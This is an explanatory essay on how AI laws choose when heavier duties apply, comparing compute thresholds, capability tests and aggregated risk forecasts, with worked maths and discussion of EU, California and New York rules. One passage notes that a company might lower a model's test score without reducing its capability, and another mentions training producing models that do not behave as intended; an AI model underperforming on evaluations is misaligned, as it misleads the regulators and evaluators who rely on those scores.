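# Should AI regulation tie its obligations to aggregated forecasts instead of fixed thresholds?

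## How a regulatory trigger works and what an aggregated forecast is

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) put their heavier duties on a few companies or models, so lawmakers need to decide in advance how to pick those out. When a company is about to train its largest model yet, for example, the law has to establish whether the company must do more than an ordinary software firm, such as report to a regulator, get an outside audit, or pause until someone has tested the model. Most existing rules compare the amount of computation in the training run with a fixed number. Proposals made in 2026 would instead use an aggregated forecast, a single number that combines several forecasts of how likely serious harm is. Under both approaches, a duty begins when a number passes a given level. People disagree about which number to use and how far it can be trusted.

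### The parts of a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Under American banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely. Assets are the indicator, $250 billion is the cutoff, and closer supervision is the obligation.

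A complete trigger also needs someone to read the indicator and a way to end the obligation. If the company alone decides whether a rule covers it, it may decide that the rule does not apply, and Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of this. The computation used to build a finished model never shrinks, so a trigger based on it stays on until regulators move the cutoff or grant an exemption, but a forecast can fall. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes ending a pause once the forecast probability that resuming work would lead to disaster has fallen for a fixed period. Without such a waiting period, a forecast hovering near the cutoff could switch a duty on and off every week.

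The main candidates for an AI indicator become available at different times. A compute threshold counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training; the European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets its cutoff at 10^25. A company can estimate that total before training starts, because it has to budget for it. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do in tests, which nobody can fully establish until the model exists. By then it is too late to impose duties on how the company chose its training data. A forecast-based trigger depends on a probability that forecasters can state before training, during it or after release, and revise whenever news arrives. As a result, a company planning in January cannot be sure which duties it will owe in June.

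Some indicators also track harm more closely than others. Computation is a rough guide to capability, and capability is a rough guide to risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) therefore recommend using compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. They consider estimated risk the ideal measure, but still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Other industries do set limits on risk itself. American aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours.

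### Two errors and the break-even probability

A trigger can impose an audit on a harmless model, or it can leave a dangerous one alone until too late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, treats these as false positives and false negatives and observes that people differ in which they would rather tolerate. How much harm a false positive does depends largely on the duty imposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends light duties, such as registering a large model with the government, arguing that imposing them needlessly does little damage. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from acting late often multiplies, while the harm from acting early often only adds up.

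Weather forecasting has had a formula for choosing a probability cutoff since the early twentieth century. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) presents a version in which a user should take precautions when the probability of bad weather times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of protection. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the probability is above 10 percent.

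That version assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Often some damage remains, which NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* lists as a "mitigated loss", and an AI safety duty will surely leave some too. So let C be the cost of the duty, L the harm, p the probability of the harm if the duty does not apply, and r the share of the expected harm that the duty averts. The expected costs are then:

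Without the duty: pL

With the duty: C + p(1 − r)L

The duty is worth imposing when pL is larger than C + p(1 − r)L. Subtracting the remaining harm from both sides leaves prL > C, and the break-even probability is

p* = C / (rL)

Suppose a pause costs $2 billion and would avert half of a $500 billion harm, or $250 billion. Requiring the pause is then worth the cost if the probability of harm is above 0.8 percent (2 divided by 250).

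Because this break-even probability is low, most activations will look like mistakes. If regulators act each time a sound forecast stands at 0.8 percent, then in 124 cases out of 125 no disaster would have followed even without action. Disaster planners already face this problem. In 1995 the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people, and the dykes held. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) adds a separate cost for acting in vain, which includes lost reputation. If that cost is $1 billion in the example above, the break-even probability rises to about 1.2 percent.

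The other inputs matter more. If the pause averts a tenth of the harm instead of half, the break-even probability is 4 percent; if the harm is $5 trillion, it is 0.08 percent. Two officials who accept the same forecast can therefore differ fiftyfold on the cutoff, and forecasters can't settle the disagreement because part of it is about how to value the harm. The formula also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average cost over many cases, which is a strained assumption for a catastrophe that might happen once. A compute threshold involves the same trade-off, since whoever picks 10^25 FLOP is implicitly guessing that models above that line are risky enough to justify the duty.

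### Conditional forecasts

The p in the formula is the probability of harm *if the duty does not apply*. A forecast of p is a conditional forecast, meaning that it gives the chance of an event assuming somebody does or does not take a stated action. Conditional forecasts need careful wording. In Abaluck's worked example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, for general access before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, with access to the model as a substantial contributing factor.

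The last clause, on causation, is the hardest to judge. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, reject forecasting questions about what AI "caused", because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. They prefer outcomes that an official statistic will settle. Forecasters may never agree on who was right if a regulator keeps the causal clause, but without it the forecast covers every biological disaster, whether or not AI was involved.

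A regulator can also estimate r from a pair of conditional forecasts. If the chance of harm is 1.2 percent without a safeguard and 0.6 percent with it, the safeguard seems to avert half the harm. This estimate can be wrong, because companies might skip a safeguard mainly when they already know that a model is harmless. The probability of harm given no safeguard would then be low, even though skipping it would be dangerous for other models. A regulator wants to know the effect of the rule itself, and Abaluck concedes that counterfactual forecasts, which estimate that effect, would be more relevant to the decision. But they depend heavily on the details of each rule, so he settles for conditional forecasts as a sign that some action is necessary.

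### Eliciting and combining forecasts

The simplest way to obtain forecasts is to survey experts. A survey reaches many people cheaply, but respondents usually lose nothing by being wrong. A second approach relies on superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate. The forecasting platform Metaculus pays such a team. A Metaculus employee, commenting on the essay by Fradkin and colleagues, said its members come from the top 0.2 percent of the platform's community.

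Prediction markets collect forecasts through trading. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of about 12 percent. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. With few traders the price is noisy, and Fradkin and colleagues note that traders who buy contracts as insurance can bias it. Prices are also less reliable over long horizons, because money tied up for five years could have earned interest elsewhere. AI models can forecast as well, and they can update thousands of probabilities a day, which no human panel will do.

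Someone then has to combine the forecasts into one number. For example, five forecasters might put the chance of a disaster at 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 10 percent, under a law with the 0.8 percent cutoff described above.

| Rule for combining | Aggregated forecast | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 percent | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.9 percent | Yes |
| Median | 0.6 percent | No |
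| Mean weighted by record, with zero weight for the 10 percent forecaster | 0.6 percent | No |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Every row uses the same five opinions. One alarmed forecaster can trigger the duty under the mean but has almost no influence under the median. This is useful if that forecaster has poor judgment, but it is a serious fault if they have seen something the others have not.

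Averages can also be wrong because they ignore whether forecasters have seen the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two experts have each seen one toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at two thirds. If they watched the same toss, two thirds is the right combined forecast. If they watched different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice and the right forecast is three quarters, but any average of their forecasts is still two thirds. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that weighted averages, by far the most popular method, are suboptimal in general. They recommend "extremizing", which means moving the average further from the long-run mean.

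This correction can go badly wrong when harms are rare. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 0.1 percent and, on separate evidence, each arrive at 0.8 percent. Their average is 0.8 percent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the correct formula for independent evidence, which is to multiply the two odds and divide by the starting odds, because both experts have already counted those. The result is about 6 percent. A version of the formula that assumes a 50 percent base rate omits the division and gives less than 0.01 percent. A statute that refers to "the aggregated forecast" without specifying how to combine the forecasts therefore leaves its indicator undefined.

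### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The break-even formula depends on calibration. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the cost-loss cutoff only for calibrated forecasts, and adds that users can generally correct a known bias by relabelling the forecasts. If events that a panel puts at 2 percent happen 1 percent of the time, a regulator can read 2 percent as 1 percent. But this correction requires a long record of settled questions, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Abaluck would test forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates and benchmark results, but whether skill carries over from those to disasters is an open question. Calibration is also not enough by itself, since a forecaster who gives the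 long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but provides no warning of a storm.

The Brier score captures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Forecast 0.8, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Forecast 0.3, event does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

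The average is 0.065. Lower is better; a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The Brier score barely separates good from bad forecasts of rare harms. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, the expected scores of a forecaster who states 1 percent and one who states 0.1 percent differ by about 0.00008, which hardly any contest could detect. Yet with a cutoff of 0.8 percent, only the first forecast would trigger the duty. Richardson found a similar gap between score and usefulness in real weather data. For heavy rain, which fell in about 2 percent of cases, the Brier skill score (the improvement over always stating the long-run frequency) was only 0.06. Users whose protection cost little relative to their losses could still get up to about 60 percent of the benefit of perfect forecasts. A forecast may therefore be useful for a low cutoff despite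 a mediocre score, but a good score on everyday questions does not prove it safe to use there.

### Automatic triggers and consulted forecasts

A forecast can require an official to act or only inform the official. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues designed a binding system for disaster relief. Staff write down in advance the forecast level, the action, its cost and the person responsible, and when a forecast reaches that level, the fund pays out and the person acts. To show what happens without such a system, they cite the 2011 famine in Somalia, which followed eleven months of early warnings. Donors covered only 47 percent of the humanitarian appeal during several months of urgent warnings, but within two months of the famine declaration, funding exceeded the full original request. In a British trial of rainfall alerts, 86 percent of emergency responders found the alerts useful and 59 percent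 acted on them. Responders also indicated that they could do little beyond raising awareness if fewer than 70 percent of alerts proved correct. People who need that much certainty will not act on a forecast of 0.8 percent, even if the formula recommends it.

Koessler and colleagues nonetheless want estimates of AI risk to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable. They also describe intermediate arrangements, in which a company must notify its regulator or run further tests after a high estimate, but the estimate alone does not stop the work. The EU's AI Act already allows for this kind of expert judgement. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model falls below the numerical cutoffs.

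## The case for fixed compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds largely agree with critics that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it a "very crude proxy for risk". They still think compute is the best way to choose which models deserve a closer look, because a regulator can apply the test before a model exists and companies have little room to dispute the result.

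### Computation as a first filter

A company can work out the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Heim and Koessler give the figures for one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. In a week that comes to:

312 × 10^12 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP would keep 10,000 such chips busy for at least five weeks. After the run, the cloud provider that rented out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

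The figure also gives a regulator some idea of how capable the model will be. More computation lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, but some abilities can appear suddenly even though loss falls smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3. Small versions could barely do arithmetic, but accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly right answer. The article responds that a nearly right answer is often useless in practice. If abilities can appear without warning, regulators have a reason to examine very large models even when nobody can name the danger in advance.

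Compute thresholds are also fairly hard to evade. A company that cuts computation to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which the regulator can accept. If the threshold were a test score instead, the company might be able to lower its model's score without making the model less capable. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts most universities and startups. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

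Supporters of fixed thresholds would use them mainly to trigger light duties: telling the regulator about the model, testing it and assessing its risks. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, could also start at the threshold, provided the company may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. This fits the break-even formula, since a light duty can be worth imposing even when it falls on many harmless models. EU law already takes this approach to online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates, although its size alone does not make it harmful.

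### The rules in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to meet this test if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

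According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, the company may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones or is safe for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the company hears the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a company cannot delay them by arguing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to them if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

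The duty to notify already relies on a forecast, because a company has to act when it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP. But this forecast is easier to get right and to check than a forecast of a biological attack, because the company controls how much compute it uses and a count of operations will soon show whether it was right.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated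 in October 2026. The amendments kept the compute threshold, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, listed as in force in September 2026.

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, anyone who has trained a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer", which must publish its safety protocols.

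New York's revenue test is new. The original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments added the same revenue test as California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

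### How many models a fixed line will cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models will cross these thresholds by the end of 2028. They began with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in past training runs and a 3.4-fold forecast based on chip supply and use, with the lower figure weighted three times as heavily.

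They then assumed that 40 percent of this computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research and to running models for users. They divided the training share among models of different sizes by extending the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90 percent of training computation. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as varying the largest run's share of the year's training computation from 5 to 50 percent.

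By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90 percent confidence. Their median estimates are as follows:

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
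| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell within their intervals. This is weak support, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They also had only about six data points for some of the assumptions, and their database leaves out less notable models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low. The totals also differ from the number of models under EU supervision, since some will never be on sale in Europe. Still, the general trend does not depend on these details, since even the low estimate of 103 models is more than four times the 24 known to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024.

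A fixed threshold therefore covers a different set of models over time. When the EU adopted 10^25, only a handful of models had passed it, and they were the most advanced in the world. The median forecast is that 27 models will exceed 10^27, a hundred times the EU threshold, by the end of 2028. Many models the Commission supervises will then be far behind the frontier, and their makers will have a good argument that these models do not match "the most advanced". The Commission will have to judge those arguments one at a time. Small companies will also cross the threshold more often, because the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. On that trend, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026.

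### Lines that follow the largest run

A law could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, instead of using a fixed number. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set this cutoff for three months at a time. If the largest run at the start of the quarter was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff would be 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the next quarter's cutoff would be 2 × 10^26, and a company planning a run of 10^26 would no longer be covered. This approach is attractive for a regulator with a fixed staff, which could expect about 15 new models each year, as the table shows, though the 90 percent intervals run from about 6 models to 35.

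Such a line gives up some of the certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive, because a company's duties depend on the size of its competitors' training runs, which they may keep secret. It also assumes that risk comes mainly from being at the frontier. This is reasonable for dangers that nobody has seen before, or if society learns to defend itself against older models. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because another company has trained a larger one.

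### Why computation predicts capability less well over time

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that this gain is equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. That makes four doublings in three years, so a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need only about 6 × 10^23 in 2026. A threshold meant to track the same level of capability would have to fall sixteenfold. But the largest training runs are growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold tied to the frontier would rise 64-fold over the same period. After three years, these two reasonable ways of updating the same threshold would give results about a thousand times apart.

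The same arithmetic suggests that the EU threshold is now too low, because it covers models far behind the frontier, but also too high, because it leaves outside the presumption some models more capable than any that existed when lawmakers chose it. If the nine-month estimate holds, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would be about as good as one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, roughly three times the computation used for the largest model released that year. Whether such models are also more dangerous depends partly on how much defences have improved since the threshold was chosen.

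Developers can also build on computation paid for by others. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and acquires much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. The EU counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, which may capture part of this. New York's original text covered models derived from a frontier model if they had similar capabilities and their computation cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition refers only to training above 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, raises a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25. Yet fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the original computation, and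 Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of 5 to 20 times more training.

The objection that has grown most since 2024 concerns inference, the computation used when somebody runs a model. A model can do better by producing many answers and selecting the best, or by reasoning for longer before it answers. Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 when it uses more computation at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put the model well below every threshold now in force. Software that gives a model tools and memory has a similar effect, and the training total includes neither this software nor the computation used at inference.

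Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that later improvements would rarely let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and that the link between compute and risk would weaken gradually. Ansari thinks training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but would keep the thresholds as a first screen. Much of the evidence is compatible with both views. If a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP becomes far more capable through longer reasoning, the threshold still covers it. The threshold fails when a dangerous model is trained with less compute, which was always possible for specialized models. For example, when researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. To address this problem, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President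 Trump has since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### Repairing the trigger, and how long it takes

Defenders reply that compute thresholds were always meant to be updated. The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the number "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which lets it change details of a law within limits set by the legislators. In New York, the amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Heim and Koessler would have regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends periodic reviews and cites a study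 that found American agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear deadline, which the AI Act's phrase "when necessary" does not provide.

Lawmakers could also index the threshold, much as they index pensions to inflation. They would set it in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, so a law might refer to 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". They would then not need to update the threshold as algorithms improve. But someone would have to measure the efficiency gain, and researchers disagree about which performance test to use. AI companies also hold the best data and have commercial reasons not to share it. Heim and Koessler therefore advise against using effective compute for regulation at present. An indexed threshold would also fall each year in actual FLOP, bringing in many smaller developers. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than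 200 did by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared.

Criteria based on the company can reduce the burden on small firms. A revenue test is easy to apply because accountants already check the figure, and it exempts a startup that has rented a lot of cheap compute. But it does little about weak proxies, because California and New York impose their heavier duties only on developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. Those duties would miss a company with $50 billion in revenue that reaches the frontier with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because it uses too little compute to count as a frontier developer. They would also miss a laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell, because it has too little revenue to count as a large one. A test based on research spending would catch the laboratory. To catch the other company, lawmakers would have to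 let a company test trigger duties by itself, which would also bring in rich companies whose models are harmless.

The EU's record on updating its threshold is poor so far. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) then listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The threshold was unchanged in September 2026, 26 months after the Act's publication. If the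 largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they became about twenty times larger over that period.

New York took about three months to change its test for which companies are covered, but the change was part of a deal made when the governor signed the bill and had little to do with new evidence about AI. The EU has no such deal to carry out. France and Germany want a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it. The Commission can change the threshold, but first it has to decide whether the threshold should mark a fixed level of capability or the current frontier.

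## The case for triggers based on capability tests

A regulator worried that a model could carry out cyberattacks can have it tested for that ability. Supporters of capability triggers argue that the test result is a better measure of danger than the amount of computation used in training. They also prefer tests to forecasts, because testers can observe what a model does today and others can repeat the test.

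### Why tie duties to what a model can do

In 2024 the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky set out this idea under the name "if-then commitments". Under these commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. He called the abilities that trigger these duties "tripwire capabilities".

People who disagree about the future can accept the same if-then commitment. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that some of the dispute about slowing AI research comes from different predictions of how far AI can automate that research. Concrete thresholds might therefore let the two sides compromise. Someone who thinks AI will never match expert hackers gives up little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does. Under a forecast-based trigger, the two sides would first have to agree on whose probability estimates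 to use.

A test can also show which safeguards a model needs. A model trained on poetry and one trained on toxins can have the same operation count, but a high score on a hacking test indicates that a model needs protections against hacking. A capability cutoff also needs no adjustment when better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability, which is a faster gain than the doubling every nine months cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

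Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would keep compute as a first filter because somebody still has to know that a model exists before testing it. Current American rules already combine compute with capability tests. Compute, along with revenue, determines which developers must publish a safety framework, and the frameworks typically use test results to determine the safeguards. According to IFP, several companies have issued frameworks to comply with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the evaluations under that policy in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2.

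### One capability trigger, step by step

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how such a framework works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts models into risk tiers. The tier for cyberattacks starts from a threat scenario in which a model carries out damaging attacks on its own for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. Attacks that now need a skilled team could then become much more common.

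The template turns this scenario into a capability level that testers can measure. A model reaches that level if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Even a model that fails half the time could help an attacker, who can try again. If attempts are independent, three of them give an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success.

To run the test, a company needs challenges of various lengths and good estimates of how long experts take to solve them. It must also give the model suitable tools and instructions, so that the score does not understate its ability. If the model solves half of the four-hour challenges but few of the eight-hour ones, it is below the tier. The company should still not wait until a later model scores exactly eight hours, because that model might reach the tier between two tests.

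METR's template requires a safety margin for this reason, and a rough calculation shows how large it might be. IFP cites data showing that the length of software engineering tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. If hacking ability grew at the same rate, a company that tests every t months would need its safeguards ready once a model reached 8 / 2^(t/7) hours:

| Time between tests | Task length at which safeguards should be ready |
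|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 hours |
| 3 months | 5.9 hours |
| 6 months | 4.4 hours |
| 12 months | 2.4 hours |

The figures depend on the test being accurate. If better tools could double the length of task a model can handle, the company should halve all the figures. Frequent testing lets a company postpone expensive safeguards without taking on more risk, although a sudden jump in ability could exceed any of these margins.

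The required safeguards depend on what the company plans to do next. Before developing a model that reaches the tier, the company must have good enough security to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. Before releasing the model, it must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Unverified customers might get answers from a weaker model. METR warns that these measures may not be sufficient, and the EU's code does not prescribe them. Companies choose their own tiers, so two companies with equally capable models may have to adopt different safeguards.

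Biological weapons are harder to test for, because a study can't ask volunteers to make one. METR's template covers models that would greatly improve a non-expert's chances of making a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. A company compares its model's scores on related tests with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models decided that each might have reached a similar level, and added safeguards as a precaution. A model with similar scores is presumed to qualify unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. So the trigger companies have used for biology is closer to being unable to rule out a dangerous ability than to having demonstrated one.

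### Using capability to set the pace of development

Several proposals in 2026 would use capability measures to slow AI development itself, not only to require safeguards on individual models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. They worried about what would happen once AI systems did most AI research. IFP responded with a plan to set thresholds for automated AI research. If automation passed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving existing models to customers or making automated research safer.

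IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Department of Commerce, to draft guidelines that include these thresholds. One candidate is the tier for AI research in METR's template. A model reaches that tier if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of human researchers. Under IFP's proposal, crossing a threshold would lead officials and companies to consider moving resources, but the move would not be automatic. They could first judge whether the measurement is right, but they could also do nothing.

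A broader option is to regulate by a composite index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so hard tests can still distinguish models with nearly perfect scores on easy ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using something like it to adjust other rules. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for serving customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Officials would change these shares if capabilities grew too fast or too slowly. The government could also forbid companies from using models above a certain index score to do AI research. The AI Futures Project considers this rule more complicated than the version it prefers, which would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

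An index score is an estimate, so the law would have to specify how to treat its margin of error. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the cutoff were 155, the model would be exempt under the central estimate but covered under the upper end of the interval. Trends in the index can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. If lawmakers had set a cutoff in 2023 that they expected models to reach in four years, the faster growth could have brought that date forward by more than a year.

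The index also measures general ability rather than danger. A company that removes hazardous biology from its training data may make its model much safer with little effect on its index score, and would get no credit under a general cutoff. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing the measure on risky abilities, especially the ability to automate AI research. But a narrower measure can draw on fewer tests and may be easier to game.

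### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing developers by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

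Perplexity = 2^L, where L = −(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N) / N

Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, so the pretraining loss L, their average, is 2 and the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and L carries the same information.

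Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past a limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Perplexity falls whether a company uses more computation or better algorithms. A reader quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it much better than compute alone for this reason. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, perplexity has also stayed useful while many ordinary tests became obsolete.

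Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss would make a poor limit by itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss would therefore leave that stage unrestricted. According to Lorica, Kaplan's article warns that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which carries its own risk of producing models that do not behave as intended, and that they could use the time to find better training methods. Lorica also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

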